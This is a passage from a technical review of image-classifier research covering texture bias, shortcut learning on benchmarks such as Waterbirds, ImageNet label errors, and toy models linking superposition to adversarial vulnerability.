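For most categories, the researchers used the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and the basic ResNet-50 got 95.4% of the unaltered set right. The experiment therefore measures which cues support correct answers, and it can't show why a network gets an ordinary photograph wrong. The selection doesn't seem to have produced the ranking of cues, because 88% of all 1,000 ImageNet classes also depended more on local shape than on texture. But texture mattered more across all the classes than it did in the selected photographs. The average class kept 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was weakened.

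### The reply, and doubts about both methods

A drop in accuracy depends on how much a network relies on a cue, but also on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing a surface. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated

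J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J_altered / J_clean, which is zero if the categories are as easy to separate as before. At equal damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when texture was the weakened cue, which reverses the earlier ranking.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced Burgert and colleagues' bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, and the shuffling of pieces with smooth warping. At one fixed pair of settings, before any matching for damage, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under warping. Burgert and colleagues also found that Gaussian blur harms outlines more than the bilateral filter does. The new alterations may therefore account for much of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on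 the alterations, networks, dataset and measurements they chose.

Cue-conflict tests also have problems. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so many of the textures are ambiguous even to people. The usual scoring also considers only a few categories. When the researchers let CNNs answer with any ImageNet class, the top answer matched the shape an average of 4% of the time and the texture 21%.

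Kim and colleagues add that a ratio is the same for a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Their own benchmark presents each cue separately and scores how high the correct class ranks among all the labels. On this benchmark, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they chose classes with clearly recognizable shapes or textures and aimed for a balance between the two, so a value near 0.5 may partly reflect that choice.

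Together, these studies make it unlikely that CNNs have a fixed, inherent texture bias. They don't establish how much a given network relies on texture, because the measured reliance changes with the images used, how they are altered and how the network's answers are scored.

### Making and breaking the preference

Researchers still use cue-conflict images to compare training methods. For example, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance makes classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape.

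Park and colleagues studied how a texture preference forms by laying an artificial pattern over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and varying how often the pattern matched the label. In one experiment, they kept the network's features fixed, trained only a new readout, and tested it on images whose pattern and object indicated different classes. When the pattern had matched the label no more often than chance in training, the readout classified 56.9% of these images by object and 4.9% by pattern. When the pattern had always matched, it classified 11.4% by object and 85.5% by pattern. A strong texture preference can therefore come from the readout alone.

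When whole networks were trained, early training with an uninformative pattern gave no lasting protection against the shortcut. The networks at first followed the pattern in only 6.8% of conflict images. This rose to 82.7% after one further pass through training data in which the pattern was a strong clue, and to 100% after 48 passes.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the preference for texture by changing the network. During training, they blurred some pictures, added speckle noise to others and shifted the colors of others. An extra branch learned to identify how each picture had been altered, while the main network was trained to prevent this. The main network also compared parts of each picture with learned examples of each class.

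On cue-conflict images, this cut the share of answers that matched the texture from 55.11% to 29.73%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.90 percentage points. But the share that matched the shape rose only from 19.11% to 29.82%, while the share that matched neither cue rose from about 26% to 40%, so more than half of the lost texture answers became other mistakes. The usual shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it would show an improvement from 26% to 50%.

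In some fields, texture is the cue a classifier ought to use. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied pictures of tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, as well as AI-generated pictures. They split each picture into frequency components. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Networks trained on these pictures based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, although the finer detail was more informative.

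Removing those components from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test pictures and by up to 40% on pictures with added fog. Şirin and colleagues call this reliance a shortcut, which is a broader use of the term than usual because the reliance also lowers accuracy on pictures like those in training. The networks did badly here because they used too little texture, so suppressing texture could make them worse.

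### From a preference to an ordinary error

A network that prefers texture when texture and shape conflict may label an object by its surface if that surface looks like something else, as with the striped sofa. This preference doesn't show how often such errors happen in ordinary photographs. The four networks in the 2018 experiment mostly followed texture when the cues conflicted, but they had classified all the source photographs correctly. When texture and shape agree, the network's preference doesn't affect its answer.

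Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to link texture to errors on real photographs, using ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong with high confidence. Their method records how a network classifies pictures of 56 kinds of texture, then assigns each photograph the texture whose typical class scores are most similar to its own. More than 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs received a texture other than the one most common for their true class, and the researchers conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

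The method is partly circular. If a network labels a photograph "honeycomb" for any reason, its scores will resemble those for honeycomb textures, and the method will tend to report a honeycomb texture. Wrong labels will therefore usually come with matching textures, even when texture didn't cause the error. Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgment. People picked the same texture out of four options in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, so the method does detect something visible. But that check used ordinary ImageNet photographs, not the misclassified ones in ImageNet-A. A stronger test would change only the texture in a misclassified photograph and see whether the network then labels it correctly.

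### Why these tests can't detect superposition

Cue-conflict and suppression experiments record only the network's outputs, so they cannot show whether training favored the link between a feature and a class or the layer had too few dimensions to represent its features separately. As in the tiger example, the feature can add the same amount to the class score in both cases. The network would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" either way, and weakening the skin texture would lower the elephant score equally.

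Cue-conflict images are also badly suited to finding interference errors. Their textures did predict their class in training, so an answer that follows the texture is most naturally a feature-reliance error. If interference pushed the network toward a third class, the shape-bias formula would discard the answer because it matched neither cue. Such answers have many other possible causes, including pictures that nobody can recognize, so their number isn't evidence of interference.

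Of these experiments, the readouts that Hermann and colleagues trained come closest to examining a network's internal representations. They show that shape information is available in a texture-biased layer, but a new readout can succeed whether or not the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The training experiments are somewhat more informative because they changed the preference for texture while the number of dimensions stayed the same, so a shortage of dimensions alone can't explain that preference. But new training data can also change which features a network stores and how their directions overlap, and none of these experiments measured those overlaps.

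## Tests for shortcuts and for faults in the dataset

Researchers can also study misleading cues in pictures that are more ordinary than cue-conflict images. They choose a cue that usually accompanies a class, sort the test images by whether the cue matches the class, and measure accuracy in each group. A network that relies on the cue should be much more accurate on the images where it matches.

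In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up two widely used benchmarks of this kind. For one of them, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the dataset in detail. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, compared with half in the test set.

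CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the misleading cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset in the usual way. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Average accuracy can be high despite poor accuracy on a small group because it weights each group by its share of the training data. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network could misclassify every test image of a waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

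Both networks classified at least 99.9% of their worst group's training images correctly, so they had fitted the rare cases without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3% when training minimized the average loss. With the same penalty, it was 84.6% under Group DRO, a method that minimizes the worst group's loss. The network had the same number of dimensions in both cases, so its size alone can't explain the low score.

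### Is the background really to blame?

The worst group is also the one with the fewest training images, which could lower its accuracy even without a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network with the normal backgrounds and with plain gray ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy as a percentage.

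| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on the matching background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All birds on gray | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The stronger the link between bird and background in training, the worse the network did on pictures that broke it. But with the background removed, all the networks recognized the birds about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a picture are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The background therefore seems to raise or lower the score without making the bird unrecognizable.

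The network in the last row was trained only on gray backgrounds, so it could not have learned from those pictures that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy still fell by 20 points when the test pictures had backgrounds. The unfamiliar scenery may have activated features that overlapped the readout by accident, which would be interference, or it may have made the birds harder to pick out. So a low worst-group score doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. Comparing the 50% and 95% networks gives better evidence, because both networks were trained on the same kinds of background and differed only in how often the background matched the bird.

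### Refitting the readout

If the network recognizes the birds but gives too much weight to the background, changing the weights in the last layer might be enough to fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method called last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the full training set, without telling it about the groups.
2. Discard the readout and freeze all the other layers.
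3. Take held-out images, keep everything in the smallest group, and sample the same number from each of the other groups.
4. Run these images through the frozen layers and fit a new readout to the activations with logistic regression. A penalty pushes many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the ten readouts.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and the average fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. These worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels.

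Le, Schlötterer and Seifert repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and reported accuracy for all four groups. The training shares below come from *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023).

| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
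| Landbird on water | 4% | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The new readout must rely less on the background, because the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shrank from 24 points to less than 3, and accuracy for landbirds on water also improved. The refitting images contain equal numbers of each class, which could make the readout answer "waterbird" more often. That alone would raise accuracy for waterbirds on both backgrounds, and it would not explain the improvement for landbirds.

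The frozen layers didn't change, so their activations already contained the information needed to recognize the birds, in a form that a weighted sum could extract. This is strong evidence that the network had not lost or garbled the bird features. On Waterbirds, the main fault was in how the readout used those features.

### Could refitting cancel interference?

A successful refit doesn't show that the features were free of interference, because a new readout can also cancel an overlap. Suppose the bird direction **v**_b and the background direction **v**_g both have length one and overlap by ρ. A readout **w** of length one can ignore the background by satisfying

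**w** · **v**_g = 0

The best such readout still reads the bird feature at a strength of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 for an overlap of 0.6 and 0.31 for an overlap of 0.95. Refitting fails completely only if the two directions coincide, although other features can more easily mask a weak reading.

A readout with d dimensions can ignore up to d − 1 unwanted directions in this way, as long as the direction it needs isn't a combination of them. Waterbirds has two classes and one main misleading cue. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 dimensions, which is more than enough to cancel one overlap, even if the layer stores far more than 2,048 features. In the earlier tiger example, the readout that ignored grass mistook lakes for tigers, but that layer had only two dimensions.

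So refitting shows that a linear readout can recover the bird despite any interference. It doesn't show whether the original readout picked up the background by accident or because the background was useful. But the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, so relying on it lowered the training loss, and the resulting mistakes are feature-reliance errors.

A classifier with 1,000 classes is a harder test, because its readouts have to ignore many more features at once. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the readout of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures with randomized textures. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on such pictures had a shape bias of 81.4%. The remaining difference in shape bias must come from the earlier layers, which may never have learned the necessary shape features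 or may have stored them in a form that a linear readout can't separate.

### Where refitting falls short

The Waterbirds networks had been trained on ImageNet first, so they may have been able to recognize birds before they were trained on the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, an easy cue, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognize. When each digit always appeared with the same kind of bottom image in training, the networks used only the digit and misclassified every picture in the worst group.

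When the easier cue matched the label in 100% of images, a new readout could still recover the harder cue with high accuracy if that cue was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the match was 99%, the readout succeeded in all three cases. A new readout can fail because the network didn't need the feature to fit the labels and never learned it, so failure isn't evidence of superposition.

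Le and colleagues tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a colored patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. After refitting, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

This looks more like a stronger tendency to answer "malignant" than the removal of a shortcut. When the researchers added patches to malignant lesions, the original network classified 65.0% of them correctly, almost the same as without patches. Patches were therefore not the reason the network missed those lesions, unless the added patches affected it differently from real ones. A simpler explanation is that the training set had more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones.

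Le and colleagues also found neurons whose heat maps highlighted the lesion when it appeared alone but the patch when both were present. Such mixed responses alone aren't evidence of superposition. The new readout still used some of these neurons. It could in principle cancel the patch signal using other neurons, but the penalty had set 96% of its weights to zero, which left few neurons available for this. Le and colleagues caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

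A refitted readout can also depend on details of the images used to fit it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) trained classifiers on a version of CelebA in which no blond man wore glasses, then tested them on blond men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 50.3% when the readout was refitted on balanced training images, compared with 80.7% on the standard split. With group DRO it fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, so neither method had produced a general rule for recognizing blond hair.

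### Looking for unknown shortcuts

Group comparisons only work if someone already suspects a cue. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tried to find shortcuts without naming them in advance. The vision transformer they describe divides a picture into 196 patches and can still run if one is missing. They removed each patch in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. This avoids covering part of the picture with a gray square, which could itself change the model's output.

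They then compared patches inside and outside a box drawn around the object:

spuriosity = (average fall for patches outside the box) / (average fall for patches inside the box)

A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more per patch than the object. A second score compares the most influential patch outside the box with the most influential one inside. On ImageNet, models with the same architecture relied on the surroundings to very different degrees depending on how they had been trained. Some classes had many images with high scores across several models, often because of watermarks or background artifacts.

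The method examines only pictures that the model classified correctly, so it finds cues that could cause errors rather than actual errors. It can also miss a cue that fills several patches, since removing one patch leaves the rest of the cue in place. Like the texture tests, it can't distinguish a learned association from an accidental overlap.

Rare classes may be especially prone to shortcuts, because their few training photographs often share the same setting. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two networks, one trained on equal numbers of images per class and the other with some classes made rare. Heat maps of the evidence each network used were similar for common classes but much less similar for rare ones. This fits their shortcut explanation, but a network that had learned a rare class badly would also produce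 a different map.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Cameras and image compression leave faint traces in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn to use these traces. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. They then compressed a chosen share of each class's training images with that setting and the rest with random settings.

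As the share rose, accuracy eventually fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, so the networks had learned a shortcut. They also became better at encoding traces of resizing and camera make, although the experimenters had linked only compression to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that networks pick up a broad range of low-level signals rather than one specific trace.

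These traces are probably a minor cause of ordinary ImageNet errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the natural association between compression and class in the 1,000-class dataset is 0.047. In the experiment, a share of 10% produced an association of about 0.1, and weak associations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy.

The concern is greater for models trained on captioned pictures from the web. In one such collection, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and the association between camera settings and topics was 0.255 in a random sample. Stojnić and colleagues selected two more samples of the same size, with associations of 0.166 and 0.396, and trained networks on all three. The stronger the association, the more the camera type interfered with matching pictures by content.

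### When the label is wrong

All of these tests rely on correct labels, but Waterbirds labels three landbird species as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. The correction removed more than a third of the remaining worst-group error without any change to the training method.

ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as the test set, contains faulty labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a classifier's predictions to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among the set's 50,000 images. Five crowd workers checked each flagged image. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the whole set, fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. These include 1,428 images for which most workers chose the label suggested by the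 classifier instead, and 597 in which most saw both classes.

This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that weren't flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators go through the entire validation set with help from several models. The annotators judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of images have more than one valid label. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

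Even when few labels are wrong, many of a good classifier's counted errors can really be correct answers, because it gets most of the clearly labeled pictures right. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked every apparent mistake of a large vision transformer on 20,000 ImageNet images for which earlier researchers had already accepted multiple labels. Of 676 apparent mistakes, 298, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the label. When they reviewed 100 of the same model's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, a newer test set, 47 fell into these categories.

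Other studies suggest that correcting the labels lowers error rates by less. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels from crowd workers for *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and the error rate of the best models fell only from about 11% to 9%. The error rate of EVA-02, the most accurate model Volkov and colleagues tested, barely changed from 8.7% with their labels. By comparison, the error rate of Vasudevan and colleagues' model fell from 10.5% on the original labels to 2.1% after their review.

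Much of this difference probably arises because Vasudevan and colleagues checked whether each disputed answer could be defended, while the other two teams compared answers with a finished list of labels, which may itself be incomplete. Volkov and colleagues report that when a language model disagreed with their annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time. Researchers therefore cannot apply a single correction to every classifier.

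### Labels as a cause of real errors

Wrong labels can also teach a network to make mistakes. EVA-02 made about 4,150 errors, judged by Volkov and colleagues' labels, on images that show a class from the list. Its accuracy on the old labels is too high to come only from images whose old label was valid, which implies that at least 1,370 of those errors repeated the old, wrong label. EVA-02 probably learned to repeat them from similar mistakes in the training labels, although Volkov and colleagues didn't examine the training set.

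Beyer and colleagues found a related effect in pictures with several valid labels. Most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's label, "desktop computer", 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. They had learned which object the labeling process tends to favor, which raised their benchmark accuracy without making them better at recognizing objects.

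Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set with a different label. A ResNet-50 matched the validation label on only 26.9% of them. After the researchers removed the duplicates and retrained the network, it matched 40.2%, so the conflicting labels accounted for roughly 100 of its counted errors.

A study that skips this check can easily report a cause for an error the model didn't make. In one of the 676 cases, the label was "bee" and the model answered "fly". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, so the model was right. A researcher who trusted the label and looked for what had raised the "fly" score would have found fly features, and might have reported that they interfere with bee features. Label faults can also distort comparisons between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors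 more often.

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 genuine mistakes by how they looked:

- 64.0% confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.
- 14.3% involved an object that isn't among the 1,000 classes but resembles one that is.
- 13.8% were put down to spurious correlations.
- 7.9% involved an unusual example of the correct class.

The 13.8% does not measure how many errors shortcuts cause. The reviewers used this category when the predicted object was absent and either the surroundings might have suggested it or it had little in common with the real object. An interference error could meet these criteria. Conversely, a network might use the background to choose between two similar dog breeds, and the reviewers would count the mistake as a confusion of similar classes.

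For a few of these cases, they also looked up the most similar training images. The model mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. The ten nearest training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was photographed that way. This is much clearer evidence of a shortcut than the category is, because it shows that the upright position and outdoor setting went with shovels in training. But the evidence comes only from a similarity search, and nobody tested whether the model's answer would change if the hammer were indoors.

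## Small synthetic models in which interference can be measured

Researchers can measure interference directly in small networks with artificial inputs, because each number in the input is one feature by construction and the direction of every feature can be read from the weights. Most of these inputs also contain no misleading cue, and in those cases a wrong answer can't come from a shortcut.

### How sparsity produces superposition

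Most of this work builds on the network of Elhage and colleagues that compresses a list of feature strengths, **h** = W**x**, and then recovers it as **x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**). Each of the n features is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The vector **h** has only m dimensions, fewer than n. Training minimizes

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error in feature i costs. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i.

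Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important on separate axes and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

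A smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability p. It could store one feature and always give the average value for the other, with an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store both in opposite directions and read them as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both readings are exact unless both features are present, in which case each is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected squared error of this option is p²/3, which is lower than the first option's when p is below 4/7. When p is 5%, sharing the dimension makes the error about 19 times smaller.

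To measure how crowded a feature is, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, a feature in an opposed pair has D = 1/2, and a feature in a pentagon has D = 2/5. The measure for the whole network is the sum of the squared lengths of all the columns, divided by m. Stored features have a length of about one and ignored features about zero, so the result is roughly the number of stored features per dimension.

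The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The networks tended to put features that often appeared together at right angles to each other, and features that never appeared together in opposite directions, which limits interference on ordinary inputs.

### The first link to adversarial examples

An attacker can choose inputs that don't follow those patterns. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so small changes to many other features add up in the first output.

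The definition of dimensionality gives the size of this effect. Suppose the attacker can add any vector of length η to the input. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature i can change by at most η times the length of row i of WᵀW. If W_i has length one, the square of that row's length is Σ_j (W_i · W_j)², which equals 1/D_i. The largest squared error is therefore

η² / D_i

This is η² for a feature with its own dimension, 2η² for one in an opposed pair and 2.5η² for one in a pentagon.

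Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, using perturbations at most 10% as long as an average input. Attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, worked poorly because the ReLU outputs were usually zero and gave no gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

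The formula gives reason to expect a close relationship. The experiment confirms that the ReLU and the bias don't cancel the effect, which wasn't obvious beforehand. But the network only copies its input and has no classes, so an "adversarial example" here is an input that it copies unusually badly. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

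### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment using 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of features present in each input from 100% to 10%, and attacked each with a little random noise followed by one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation was about 0.99. (The printed formula divides by the 100 features instead of the 20 dimensions, which looks like a slip, because the text treats a value above 1 as superposition.)

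Vulnerability to the gradient attack dipped sharply where the networks arranged their features in opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but they suggest that some arrangements are easier to attack than others, so vulnerability can't depend only on the number of features per dimension.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. They also used a better control, adversarial training, which can change superposition while the sparsity stays the same. New networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity. In the pair they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network as in the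 ordinary one.

This shows that training for robustness can reduce superposition, but not that the reduction made the networks robust, because many were more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Adversarial training also didn't remove superposition entirely. Elhage and colleagues did remove it in a brief earlier trial, but only with attacks 80% as long as the input.

The effect may not hold outside these networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its dictionary. In networks trained on images, adversarial training could raise this number while improving robustness, typically when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell. This estimate isn't the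 same quantity as features per dimension in a toy model, but the two had a correlation of 0.94 in toy models, where the true value is known.

### Deriving the best attack on a classifier

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier. Each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network computes **h** = W_e **x** and then the class scores **z** = W_d **h**, with no ReLU. Because **h** has only m < k dimensions, the class directions have to overlap.

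In a synthetic task, the rule that determines the correct class is known, so experimenters can apply it to the attacked input and check that the correct answer hasn't changed. With photographs, they have to assume it hasn't.

The best attack follows in a few lines. Let y be the correct class, t the wrong class that the attacker wants, and **w**_y and **w**_t their readouts. Adding **δ** to the input moves **h** by W_e **δ**, which changes the score difference z_t − z_y by

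(**w**_t − **w**_y) · W_e **δ** = **g** · **δ**, where **g** = W_eᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_y)

Among all vectors **δ** of length η, this product is largest when **δ** points in the same direction as **g**. The best attack is therefore

**δ*** = η **g** / ‖**g**‖

Each entry of **g** is **v**_i · (**w**_t − **w**_y), where **v**_i is the direction in which the network stores input i, and **w**_t and **w**_y are the two readouts. The attack changes the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class's direction overlaps with **w**_t − **w**_y.

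In one arrangement from their appendix, three classes share two dimensions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, −0.71), and each class's readout equals its direction. Suppose an input has evidence of 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and none for C. The scores for A and B are 0.45 and 0.50, so the network correctly answers B. An attack to turn B into A moves the evidence along **g** = (1, −1, 1.41). With a length of 0.04, it changes the evidence to 0.47, 0.48 and 0.03. B still has the most evidence, but the small amount of evidence for C raises A's score to 0.49 and lowers B's to 0.46, so the network now answers A.

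If C had a dimension to itself, the best attack would change only A and B. A change of the same length, 0.04, would then bring the evidence for A to 0.478 and for B to 0.472. The network would answer A, but A would now be correct, so this would not be an adversarial example.

### Predicted attacks and the attacks a search finds

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions averaged zero. Adding a ReLU and biases to the two larger networks did not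 change their averages of 0.96 and 0.92.

In the largest network, with a smaller attack budget, the similarity was 0.97 for PGD. It was lower for attacks that don't use the gradient directly: 0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient from repeated queries, and 0.55 for a random search guided by the scores.

The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is close to a description of that gradient, whether or not the class directions overlap. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. An independent replication posted online in 2026 supports this. Its PGD attacks had a similarity of 1.00 with the formula in all three networks, probably because they ran to the end instead of stopping at the first wrong answer. The attacks also matched the formula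 in networks with as many dimensions as classes, where they failed to change the answer.

The replication also compared the direction predicted by the formula with random directions that happened to produce a successful attack. Their average similarity was 0.64 in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest. An attack can therefore succeed without following the predicted direction closely, especially when there are many dimensions.

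### Removing the compression

A better test of superposition is to remove it, which Stevinson and colleagues did by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The table shows their percentages and those of the replication.

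| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The figures of 98.7% and 92.0% without compression seem inconsistent with zero successful attacks. Robust accuracy also counts as errors the inputs that the network misclassifies before any attack, which may explain the gap.

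The trend is the same in every column, but the two sets of results differ by up to about 19 points, partly because the replication trained its networks for four times as many steps and used a stronger attack. The original study's released code lacked the random starting points and restarts that its text describes.

Within a column of the table, models with more classes per dimension also have more classes, so attacks might succeed more often simply because there are more wrong answers to aim for. The table allows a rough check, since robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In the replication, these figures were 18.7% and 70.5%. So the number of classes can't explain the result, and the crowding of classes into few dimensions probably does.

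Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's evidence unchanged, as the formula predicts. In the replication, attacks succeeded more often between pairs of classes with larger overlap.

### Why attacks transfer

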